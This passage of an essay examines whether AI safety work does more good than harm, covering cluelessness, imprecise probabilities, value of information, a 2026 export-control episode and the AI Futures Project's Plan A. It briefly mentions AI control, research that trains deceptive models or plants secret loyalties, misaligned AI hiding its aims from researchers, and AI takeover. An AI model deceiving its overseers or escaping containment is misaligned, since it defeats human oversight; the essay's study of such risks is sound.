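
Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They mainly worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about the risks. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and they argue that if it can't act alone because its competitors won't do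 the same, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

The policies clearly changed what companies wrote down and some of what they built. It is much less clear what would have happened without them. Companies might have added many of the same safeguards anyway, to avoid scandals and lawsuits. Legislators might have passed nothing, or set stricter limits instead of requiring companies to publish frameworks that the companies had largely designed.

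### Would it help to double everything?

Wiblin thought so much doubt about individual projects was hard to reconcile with the likely effect of expanding the whole field. He asked Karnofsky to imagine twice as many people working on every kind of AI safety at once, from studying the internal workings of AI systems to improving how governments and companies oversee them. Wiblin expected this to produce more and better work, and found it hard to see how it could make the world worse. Giving such an expansion only a 51% chance of helping seemed too pessimistic to him.

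Karnofsky saw no contradiction, because "when you increase your sample size, your noise goes down." Each person may be only slightly more likely to help than to harm, but some of their mistakes will cancel out, so their combined effort is more likely to help than any one person's. He agreed that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds than 51 to 49. But someone choosing a single project still has to accept that it may do harm, and even an attempt to double the whole field could be counterproductive.

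The statistics support him if projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose each has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. About a hundred such projects have a 58% chance of doing more good than harm in total. The chance rises to 74% with a thousand projects and 98% with ten thousand.

But if good safety results generally encourage companies to rush, most successful projects will do harm for the same reason. In the extreme case, where either all the projects help or all of them do harm, ten thousand projects have the same 51% chance of doing good overall as one. Even if the correlation between any two projects is just 0.01, that chance stays below about 58%, however many projects there are.

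Karnofsky said that people's effects would be partly uncorrelated and partly opposed. For example, one group may push to centralise control of AI while another pushes to spread it out. Opposed effects make the total effect more predictable, but if the groups cancel each other's mistakes, they also cancel some of each other's successes.

A better defence of Wiblin's proposal is that doubling everything avoids some kinds of backfire. No approach loses people to another, because all of them grow. Doubling can also meet Dai's objection in the example where a company needed ten years to fix a visible problem and researchers needed nine to solve a hidden one. It would cut these times to five years and four and a half, so the researchers would still finish before the release. But this only works if somebody has already started on the hidden problem, and Dai is most worried about problems that hardly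 anyone has noticed.

So Wiblin is probably right about a balanced expansion, especially one that includes neglected problems. That is some reason to think the average safety project does more good than harm, but it doesn't show which projects are better than average. A single researcher can't do a little of everything. Donors can come closer by spreading money across many approaches, but they don't always do so. By Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined.

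## Can anyone know whether an action will help in the long run?

In their 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Karnofsky how confident anyone could be that a well-chosen AI project would do good, and whether 60% was reasonable or it was more like 51%. Wiblin recalled that ten years earlier people had often talked about 51/49, because the effects of anything they did would bounce through a "pinball machine" for years before they mattered.

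Karnofsky thought people had somewhat more clarity now, but not much. He said most people who go into AI hope to improve the next several billion years, and that anyone who feels confident of doing so is wrong. Wiblin suggested the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. He thought most work on alignment or security would make no difference over 20 to 50 years, but he gave the work that did about a 60/40 chance of helping. Over a billion years, he thought 51/49 sounded more realistic. Karnofsky agreed 60/40 was more reasonable for smaller aims. For the largest aims, he thought even 51/49 was too optimistic, and that the more people learned, the closer the chance of helping would get to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount.

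A simple model of the pinball machine shows how the same project can deserve both estimates. Suppose an action certainly helps at first, but at every later turning point there is a 10% chance that its effect switches from good to bad or back again. After *n* turning points, the chance that it is still helping is

½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ

This comes to about 60% after seven turning points and 51% after 17. After 50, it is within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. If lock-in stopped the switching after seven turning points, the estimate would stay at about 60% however long the future lasted.

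Karnofsky still recommends the field, because even a 51% chance of helping is valuable if it concerns "maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". But his doubt about whether the work helps or harms is one reason he doesn't think AI is several orders of magnitude better than global health as a cause. He said that even giving out bed nets to prevent malaria would have close to a 50/50 chance of helping if judged by its effects on all future generations.

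### Crucial considerations

Karnofsky said that whenever he returns to a project, he has new thoughts about whether it is good or bad. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, called the most disruptive thoughts of this kind "crucial considerations". These are ideas or facts that, once taken into account, would overturn a conclusion about what to aim for. He imagined a hiker with a map and compass who is working out the exact direction to walk and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the compass needle has come loose and could be pointing anywhere, so the careful steering was useless.

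One such idea can overturn a conclusion and the next can restore it. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which could improve medicine and clean energy but could also give terrorists new weapons. Somebody will probably develop it eventually, so it may be better for responsible people to get there first. But if they are already ahead, more money would only leave less time to prepare. Yet nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, so perhaps they should start at once. However, superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence, so it would be better for superintelligence to come first. That is a reason to oppose the funding, but doing so might annoy scientists who could otherwise help make nanotechnology safer.

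Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder. He saw no reason to think this one ended where he had stopped reasoning, so he had little reason to trust the answer he had reached.

Bostrom thought people who try to do the most good for everyone, over all time, are especially likely to meet such ladders. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but nobody has experience of improving the next billion years. He gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that announcements take less time. The list's largest effect on the far future might be to bring AI slightly closer, and he thought this seemingly obvious improvement might well make the world worse on average.

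These examples give an exaggerated impression of how often further thought will overturn what people now believe, partly because the definition leaves out discoveries that confirm the present course. Probability theory also limits how much reversal anyone can expect. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a project helps, and expects a new argument to have an even chance of lowering this to 40%. They must then expect the argument to otherwise raise it to 80% on average. If they expect a lower average, 60% was too high to begin with.

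An unbiased person should expect new evidence to move their estimate further from 50% on average, in one direction or the other. Karnofsky's prediction that estimates will move towards 50% therefore makes sense only if people are now overconfident, as he thinks they are. Both he and Bostrom have seen new arguments reverse many conclusions, but neither has counted how often a new argument left the conclusion unchanged.

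### When unknown effects cancel

Philosophers say we are clueless when we have no adequate grounds for judging whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. James Lenman argued in 2000 that cluelessness is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his reasoning. Many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial actions lead to ones that do. Each of those people will affect countless others, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

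In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which slightly changes the journeys of strangers they pass. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child does is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

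These effects won't cancel out in reality. If many effects are the same size and each is as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. A hundred such effects typically add up to about ten times the size of one, and 10,000 to about a hundred times. So Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her.

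But Greaves thinks the effects do cancel in expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. She calls such cases simple cluelessness. Suppose the help itself is worth +1, and the unknown effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000. Helping then has about a 50.004% chance of making the world better, but its expected value is +1. So a "50+ε%" chance of making the world better is not by itself a reason to despair.

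Lenman rejects the principle of indifference, which treats two possibilities as equally likely if nothing favours either. The principle can produce contradictions. If somebody is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be a half, because it is either red or not, or a tenth, if there are ten possible colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that nobody can do without it altogether. For example, doctors use something like it when they interpret medical trials. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly argues that people can't defend the principle independently but would have to give up practical reasoning without it.

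Greaves seems right about the old lady, since every story about helping her has an equally plausible twin about not helping her.

### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks there is a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

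Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Evaluators can estimate how many young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population. The children may grow up to have children, and parents may have fewer babies when more of their children survive. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether population growth would be good or bad for everyone else, and the effect on other people could be larger than the benefit to the children. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide good healthcare.

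The principle of indifference doesn't help here. The arguments that the world has too many people are quite different from the arguments that it has too few, so they lack the symmetry that would make them cancel exactly. It would also be strange to give every disputed claim a 50% chance just because the arguments are inconclusive.

Many decisions about AI are like this. Having fewer developers would tend to make coordination easier but also concentrate power. Both effects are predictable enough to matter, and they are too different to assume that they cancel out. Pausing AI and speeding it up are also complex cases, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem.

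*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. Choosing a degree, having a child and giving up caffeine also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows exactly how to weigh, yet most people decide without much anguish. She suggests that either donors worry too much about this difficulty or she hasn't identified what really troubles them.

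### A range instead of a number

Greaves explores the idea that someone facing complex cluelessness shouldn't have a single probability. If the evidence doesn't favour one figure over several others, a person can keep the whole set, known as imprecise probabilities.

Suppose helping is worth +10 and harming is worth −10. If the chance of helping is *p*, the expected value is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

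If an action is worth +10 when it helps and −10 when it harms, a chance of helping of exactly 51% gives an expected value of +0.2. If the stakes are a million times larger, the expected value is +200,000, which could easily justify devoting a career to it. But if the evidence only narrows the chance to between 45% and 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −1 to +2. Multiplying the stakes by a million then gives a range from −1 million to +2 million, and it is still unclear whether to act.

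This differs from a tie, in which any small bonus would make one option better. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to the action here only changes the range to between −0.5 and +2.5, which still includes zero.

Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, an option is acceptable unless another option is better on every probability in the set, so both acting and not acting would be acceptable. Under the strictest rule, an option must be at least as good as every other on every probability in the set, so neither would be acceptable. Greaves doesn't think either rule explains why people find such choices so uncomfortable, since in both cases they could simply pick one. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which option is acceptable, which describes the discomfort well but doesn't relieve it.

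### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem is worse than conflicting arguments, because people are unaware of many possible consequences and understand others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a world where people lose everything and one where they keep 1% of the reachable universe.

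DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps. First, preferring one action for its total consequences requires some reason to think that an idealised version of oneself, who could add up all the consequences, would expect more good from it. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is too vague has no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding of the consequences for all beings, until the end of time, is too vague. He concludes that the good of everyone, counted impartially, never gives anyone a reason to choose one action over another. People would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

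DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown consequences cancel out, as they do for the old lady, because every new discovery gives people evidence about the possibilities they haven't found yet. For example, an advocate for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. This may be a sign that other dangers remain undiscovered, but nobody knows how strong a sign. People also tend to notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they know about are a biased sample.

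DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI control, the effort to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In his example, a project could change two probabilities. The chance that misaligned AI locks in its values and settles space might fall by two percentage points, or rise by one, perhaps because the project makes companies complacent. The chance that benevolent people's values last might rise by one point or fall by half a point. So even if the benevolent future were the only one with any value, the project's effect could be anything from a loss of 0.5% of that value to a gain of 1%.

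DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. But he chose ranges that include zero, so they illustrate his conclusion rather than prove it. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that reasonable ranges for work on AI risk are narrow enough that the case for it still holds. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work can backfire.

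West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, is more hopeful. He treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, and argues that people can then estimate how much they are missing. That may apply to someone who has the relevant facts but too little time to think them through, but it is less reassuring if the missing facts are about how a superintelligence would behave.

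### Where does the range begin?

Using a range of probabilities still involves arbitrary choices. In the example with values of +10 and −10, if the chance of success is between 51% and 60%, the expected value is between +0.2 and +2, so the project is clearly worth doing. If the range starts at 49% instead, the lowest expected value is −0.2, and it's no longer clear whether the project is worth doing. People who can't tell whether the chance of success is 49% or 51% probably can't tell which figure their range should start at.

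Magnus Vinding made a similar objection in the Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for replies to DiGiovanni, which attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Vinding thinks it is implausible that a single conflicting probability can eliminate a clear preference. He proposes measuring how strongly the range supports an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the ranges' combined width. For a project worth between −1 and +2, compared with doing nothing, this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third. One judge liked the idea but thought the edges of people's ranges were too fuzzy even for this measure.

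The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion is too sweeping because some actions can be ruled out even with imprecise probabilities. Suppose nobody has any idea how likely it is that alignment is hard. Slowing AI down is worth +10 if alignment is hard and −10 if it is easy, and speeding AI up is worth the reverse. A third policy is worth −2 either way. Neither slowing down nor speeding up is better than the third policy in both cases, but tossing a coin between them has an expected value of zero in both, so the third policy can't be best. The argument leaves open the biggest question, which is whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

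The judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. *Results* says that no essay significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the top prize of up to $50,000. All three had already written in support of cluelessness or closely related ideas, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the critics failed.

### A resignation

Clifton had already changed his career because of such arguments. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He stepped down in January 2025 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

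Clifton (2025), in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, wrote that he stepped down because he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks decrease or increase total expected suffering. He had thought for six years that this work was the most important thing in the world, and felt "no small sense of loss". The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously but thought the work should continue.

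Clifton kept a part-time role at the centre during the handover and began directing animal welfare grants at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his values were more likely to support this work, but he wasn't sure whether cluelessness undermined it too.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, co-written by Luc Brinkman, says that Clifton left for reasons similar to Karnofsky's doubts. Both worry about whether their work does more good than harm, but they draw different conclusions. Karnofsky thinks his chance of helping is very slightly better than even, and carries on. Clifton thinks there are no grounds for saying whether the expected effect is good or bad, so even enormous stakes gave him no reason to stay.

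### Using a single best estimate anyway

Someone could accept that the evidence is poor and still choose a single number. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Mogensen is less sympathetic and calls it a "Naive Response", because no single number could reasonably summarise so many uncertainties.

Richard Chappell defends best estimates in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He agrees that nobody has a procedure for finding the right probability, but says this doesn't make all probabilities in a range equally reasonable. He also says that claiming nobody could ever reach a reasonable answer to a question is much stronger than finding it very difficult. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than he is in any philosophical argument implying that nobody can tell.

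A commenter asked Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good in the long run, because the survivors might become more peaceful or kinder aliens might replace humanity. The commenter asked why anyone should trust one guess over the other. Chappell replied that people could ask the same about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. The commenter answered that some judgements have been tested, since people who thought it was safe to jump off cliffs died, but that nothing has weeded out bad guesses about the next billion years.

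The commenter has the better argument about the far future, but someone who refuses to use single estimates can miss an obvious gain. Suppose a person thinks an event has between a 30% and 70% chance of happening. One bet pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays $15 if it doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. Each has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Adam Elga used a principle about such sequences of choices to argue that probabilities should be precise. Chandler rejects his argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. A person who plans ahead can keep a range of probabilities and still accept both bets.

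If people rely on a single estimate of the chance that an action will help, a career or a billion-dollar grant may depend on whether that estimate is 49% or 51%, a difference no evidence can reveal. Two equally well-informed people could each conclude that the other is doing great harm.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* describes a more pragmatic reply, which is that people lose nothing by assuming DiGiovanni is wrong, because if he is right, they have no reason to do one thing rather than another. But they may lose something if they have reasons to act besides the long-run effects. For example, someone who breaks a promise for the sake of the far future loses the value of keeping it and may gain nothing.

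### Setting some effects aside

Another option is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and judge an action by the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls this bracketing and develops two versions of it. A donor using this approach might fund bed nets because they save children, and leave out the unknown effects on later generations.

Versions of bracketing differ in how they decide what to leave out. Suppose an action takes 1 unit of welfare from Ann and 4 each from Ben and Carla, but also gives either Ben or Carla a prize worth 10, and nobody has any idea which. The total change in welfare is 10 − 9, or +1. But Ben's expected gain could be anywhere from −4 to +6, and so could Carla's. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately and leaves out Ben and Carla because it is unclear whether either should expect to gain or lose. Only Ann's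 loss counts, so the action is wrong. Top-down bracketing starts with the largest group whose total is clear, which here is all three people, so the action is right.

Bottom-up bracketing fits the idea that morality is about particular people, but here it rules out an action that certainly does more good than harm. It may also give little guidance in practice. One judge in the Forum's competition thought that bed nets would probably be good for some far-future people and bad for others, so these effects would be unclear only when added up. The answer can also change if one brackets by place, or by moments in people's lives, instead of by person.

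Bracketing also changes people's goals. Someone who went into AI to improve the next billion years would have to set aside most of their original reason for doing so. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept bracketing should arguably prioritize causes with nearer benefits.

### Do effects fade?

People would have less to worry about if an action's effects died away. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond, and G. E. Moore suggested something similar in 1903. A commenter on Clifton's resignation thought that nearly all of an action's effects would occur within the first 100 years or so.

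Greaves's example of the old lady shows that actual effects needn't fade, since the number of people whose existence depends on that moment grows with each generation. But the predictable part of the effects might still fade. If it halves every 20 years, only 3% is left after a century, and the total over all time is about 29 times the effect in the first year. Distant effects would then hardly matter to a decision, even if they turned out to be huge.

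But a few effects may not fade. If an action had a one-in-a-million chance of making an equally large benefit last for a billion years, that chance would be worth a thousand times the first year's effect, compared with 29 times for all the effects that fade. Extinction and lock-in are the obvious ways for an effect to last. So anyone who relies on effects fading must believe that their action has practically no chance of affecting either, or that good and bad lasting effects are equally likely. This is easier to believe about donating a bed net than about training a superintelligence. And if it were true of everything people could do about AI, they would have no reason to work on AI for the sake of the far future.

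### Judging by nearer outcomes

Bostrom pointed out that chess players can't calculate every possible game to its end, so they look some moves ahead and then judge the position by simple signs, such as who has more pieces and whose king is safer. He suggested similar signs for the long-run future. For example, more international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI looked good to him, but he couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad.

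Chappell proposes a general rule that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. He thinks it is common sense that saving lives and giving people more freedom usually lead to further benefits. The commenter who invented Anti-Richard replied that Chappell presumably treats the rule as only one consideration among many, since he doesn't call for human extinction despite the enormous harm people now do to farmed animals.

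The rule needs to be only slightly reliable to be useful, but it does need to be reliable. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of making the world of 2050 better and a 40% chance of making it worse. If the long-run effect has the same sign as the effect in 2050 in 55% of cases, the chance that the project helps in the long run is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51

If the signs match in only 45% of cases, the project has a 49% chance of helping, so it is more likely to do harm than good. Chess players know that an extra queen is a good sign because they have seen how many games ended, but nobody has seen how a transition to transformative AI ends.

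People can also care about nearer outcomes for their own sake. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* quotes Vinding's example in which a passer-by would be right to help a stranger in torment without knowing whether this improves the world overall. But someone who acts on this view gives up the claim to be doing what is best for everyone who will ever live. Karnofsky told Wiblin that anyone who wants a smaller but more reliable benefit should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare instead.

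People who care mainly about the next few decades can still have reason to work on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10% chance, if progress is rapid, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. With eight billion people alive, cutting that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 800,000 lives on average. A person could value that without any view about the next billion years, but they would still need reason to think their work makes the catastrophe less likely.

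## What is it sensible to do when the effect of acting is in doubt?

People who can't tell whether their actions will help still have to choose what to do. A donor has to decide where to put their money, and a government that declines to regulate AI has also made a decision. In 2021, Karnofsky advised looking for robustly helpful actions, those that look good under most plausible views of the situation.

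### Karnofsky's list, then and now

Holden Karnofsky named four kinds of action that might help on his blog, Cold Takes. One was technical research on alignment, such as training AI on human feedback or working out how AI systems reason. Another was strategic research on the big open questions, to give people a better idea of what else to do. The third was helping governments and societies become "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders. The fourth was spreading ideas and building communities, because very few people in AI companies or governments took misalignment seriously and cared about the outcome for the whole world.

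He was less sure about donations. He wrote that even $1 trillion sent to the right place wouldn't let everyone stop worrying, because the world was mainly short of attention and understanding.

Nothing on the list requires choosing between the caution view and the competition view. A thoughtful government would be both a safer winner of a race and a better partner in a treaty. This makes the list look robust, but every item has turned out to need qualifications.

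Training on human feedback helped turn language models into popular products, which may have sped up the race. Strategic research has not brought much agreement. The AI Futures Project spent a year on a detailed plan for handling superintelligence. The day after the plan's release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Better government is more a goal than a method, and Karnofsky now thinks almost any AI policy has a high chance of doing harm. Spreading ideas can also backfire if people hear only that AI will be powerful.

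In 2021, Karnofsky ended his series with *Call to Vigilance* because he had too few safe recommendations for the usual call to action. It asks readers to take any robustly good actions they can and otherwise prepare to act later, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. They can prepare by learning about AI and national security, moving towards relevant careers and meeting others who are interested. His most immediate request was that readers fill in a form about their skills, because he often needed a particular kind of person for a job and didn't know who was available.

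Preparation is only useful if there is time to use it. Karnofsky gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060, so five years of study would have taken up about an eighth of the wait when he wrote. Kokotajlo now gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, someone who starts a five-year degree today will probably graduate too late.

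By July 2025 Karnofsky had much more to recommend. He told 80,000 Hours that there were now dozens of well-defined projects. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive and practise catching it, or look for ways to stop anyone planting a secret loyalty in a model. In 2021 models were too weak for much of this work.

This is consistent with his doubts about the long run. A project can have a clear goal, a good chance of reaching it within two years, and an unknown effect on the next billion years. People have become better at telling whether they achieved their goals, which is different from knowing whether they should have pursued them.

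Policy researchers have produced a similar list for the risks of AI automating its own development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* looks for measures that are cheap or clearly useful even if this automation never happens. The measures should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. These criteria address the main fears of people who hold the competition view and of people who worry about concentration of power, so a policy that meets the criteria is robust in roughly Karnofsky's sense.

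### What an answer would be worth

Strategic research can be worth a great deal if it changes what people do. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the choice is between slowing AI down and pressing on:

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| Press on | −10 | +8 | −1 |

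Someone who has to choose now should slow down, which has an expected value of +2. If they could first learn whether alignment is hard, they would slow down if it were hard and press on if it were easy, for an average of (10 + 8) ÷ 2, or +9. Learning the answer first is therefore worth up to 7 points, minus whatever is lost by waiting.

Real research is less reliable than that. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, acting on its result yields an average of 5.6 points, so the study is worth 3.6 points. If it is right 60% of the time, it is worth only 0.2 points. Below about 59% it is worth nothing, because slowing down would be the sensible choice whatever the study found. Pressing on is better only if the chance that alignment is hard is below 41%, and such a weak study could not lower that chance from 50% to below 41%.

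This also explains why people with strong opinions are impatient with calls for more research. For someone who is 95% sure that alignment is hard, even a perfect answer to that question is worth only 0.7 points.

Waiting has drawbacks too. If each year of delay subtracts one point, the study that is right 80% of the time is worth doing if it takes three years but not if it takes four. And if companies keep developing AI during the study, someone may build a misaligned superintelligence before it is finished.

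There may be no reliable way to study alignment, because a misaligned AI could hide its aims from the researchers. A reliable study would also help only if the people making the decision cared about the result. A company that expects to profit from continuing development may not change its plans even if research shows that alignment is hard.

### Keeping options open

When we have to make a first decision before we learn the answer, it helps to start with something reversible. Such a choice has option value, the extra worth that comes from leaving later choices open. In the example, someone who slows down now loses only time and can still press on if alignment turns out to be easy, but someone who presses on and loses control of a superintelligence can't go back.

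Two proposals would create options for managing rapid AI development without committing anyone to slowing it down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) imagines the American government taking charge of developing AI that matches people at most tasks. One of the project's priorities would be the ability to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely. IFP, a think tank, wants America to use its official talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

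A sensible person can't lose by having an extra option that affects nobody else, because they can ignore it. But many important options in AI policy belong to governments. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that giving a government an option isn't neutral, since the government may then use it, and perhaps not as its advocates had hoped. Suppose that officials who could halt AI training would use this power well in 30% of futures, badly in 40%, and not at all in the other 30%. If good use is worth +10, bad use −10, and no use 0, creating the power has an expected value of −1.

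Companies and other countries may also react to a power that nobody ever uses. A company might move its data centres abroad or keep its best results secret.

### Two weeks without Fable

The American government used such a power on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. According to Lawfare, this was the first time export controls had restricted access to an AI model.

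The step was easy to reverse. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Someone who favours reversible steps could say this one worked as it should, because the government stopped two models it was worried about, looked into the risk, and let them return in less than three weeks.

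But people disagree about what worried the government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some say Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Others think the order continued a feud that began when Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a recent executive order had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, but the letter then imposed it on a company already fighting the government in court.

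Lifting the controls didn't undo all their effects. The Center for American Progress thinks the order turned a scheme for reviewing new models into the beginnings of a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

The episode mostly supports Karnofsky. The same power could stop a dangerous model or punish a company that had annoyed the President, and outsiders still can't tell which happened. But the power didn't come from a recent law. Just Security notes that the department already had the authority to send such letters, though it had never issued one this broad. So opposing new powers isn't enough to prevent misuse, and people who worry about it may do more good by arguing for limits on existing powers, such as a published standard, an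 expiry date and a quick appeal.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for gaining time is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and four colleagues released in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but it describes what they think people should do. In their announcement, they call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". They chose the scenario format because they think most AI policies start to seem unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

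In the story, America and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before a race to superintelligence would have got out of hand. It has four main terms:

- Nobody may let AI research speed up explosively by handing it over to AI.

- Companies must publish their research, including how they train their models. Conversations with customers can stay private.

- Companies in many countries may catch up with the leaders.

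- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing it.

The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. Guards, searches and other AI systems keep these systems inside secure data centres, where huge numbers of them work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

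The world of Plan A changes quickly, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the plan as "slow everything down". The economy doubles in size about once a year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the rest live on a public dividend that starts at $25,000 a year per person and reaches $1.6 million two years later.

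Neither country has to trust the other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help find others. The team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites, where the other could install monitoring equipment and send auditors. Alexander says the equipment would take a year or two to develop. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with those chips.

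That decade is one reason the plan doesn't call for simply waiting a century. Another is that treaties fail, as when Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, three years before it expired. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have too many places to check. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

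The team gives a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without the plan and 15% with it. Raising the plan's chance of adoption from 10% to 11% would then cut the overall risk by 0.45 percentage points, which is a lot for a proposal that probably won't be adopted.

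### How Plan A could backfire

This calculation assumes that people either adopt the plan or carry on as before. They could also adopt it and then abandon it, which might be worse than never starting. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds back software while countries keep building chips. Total computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without a deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without a deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

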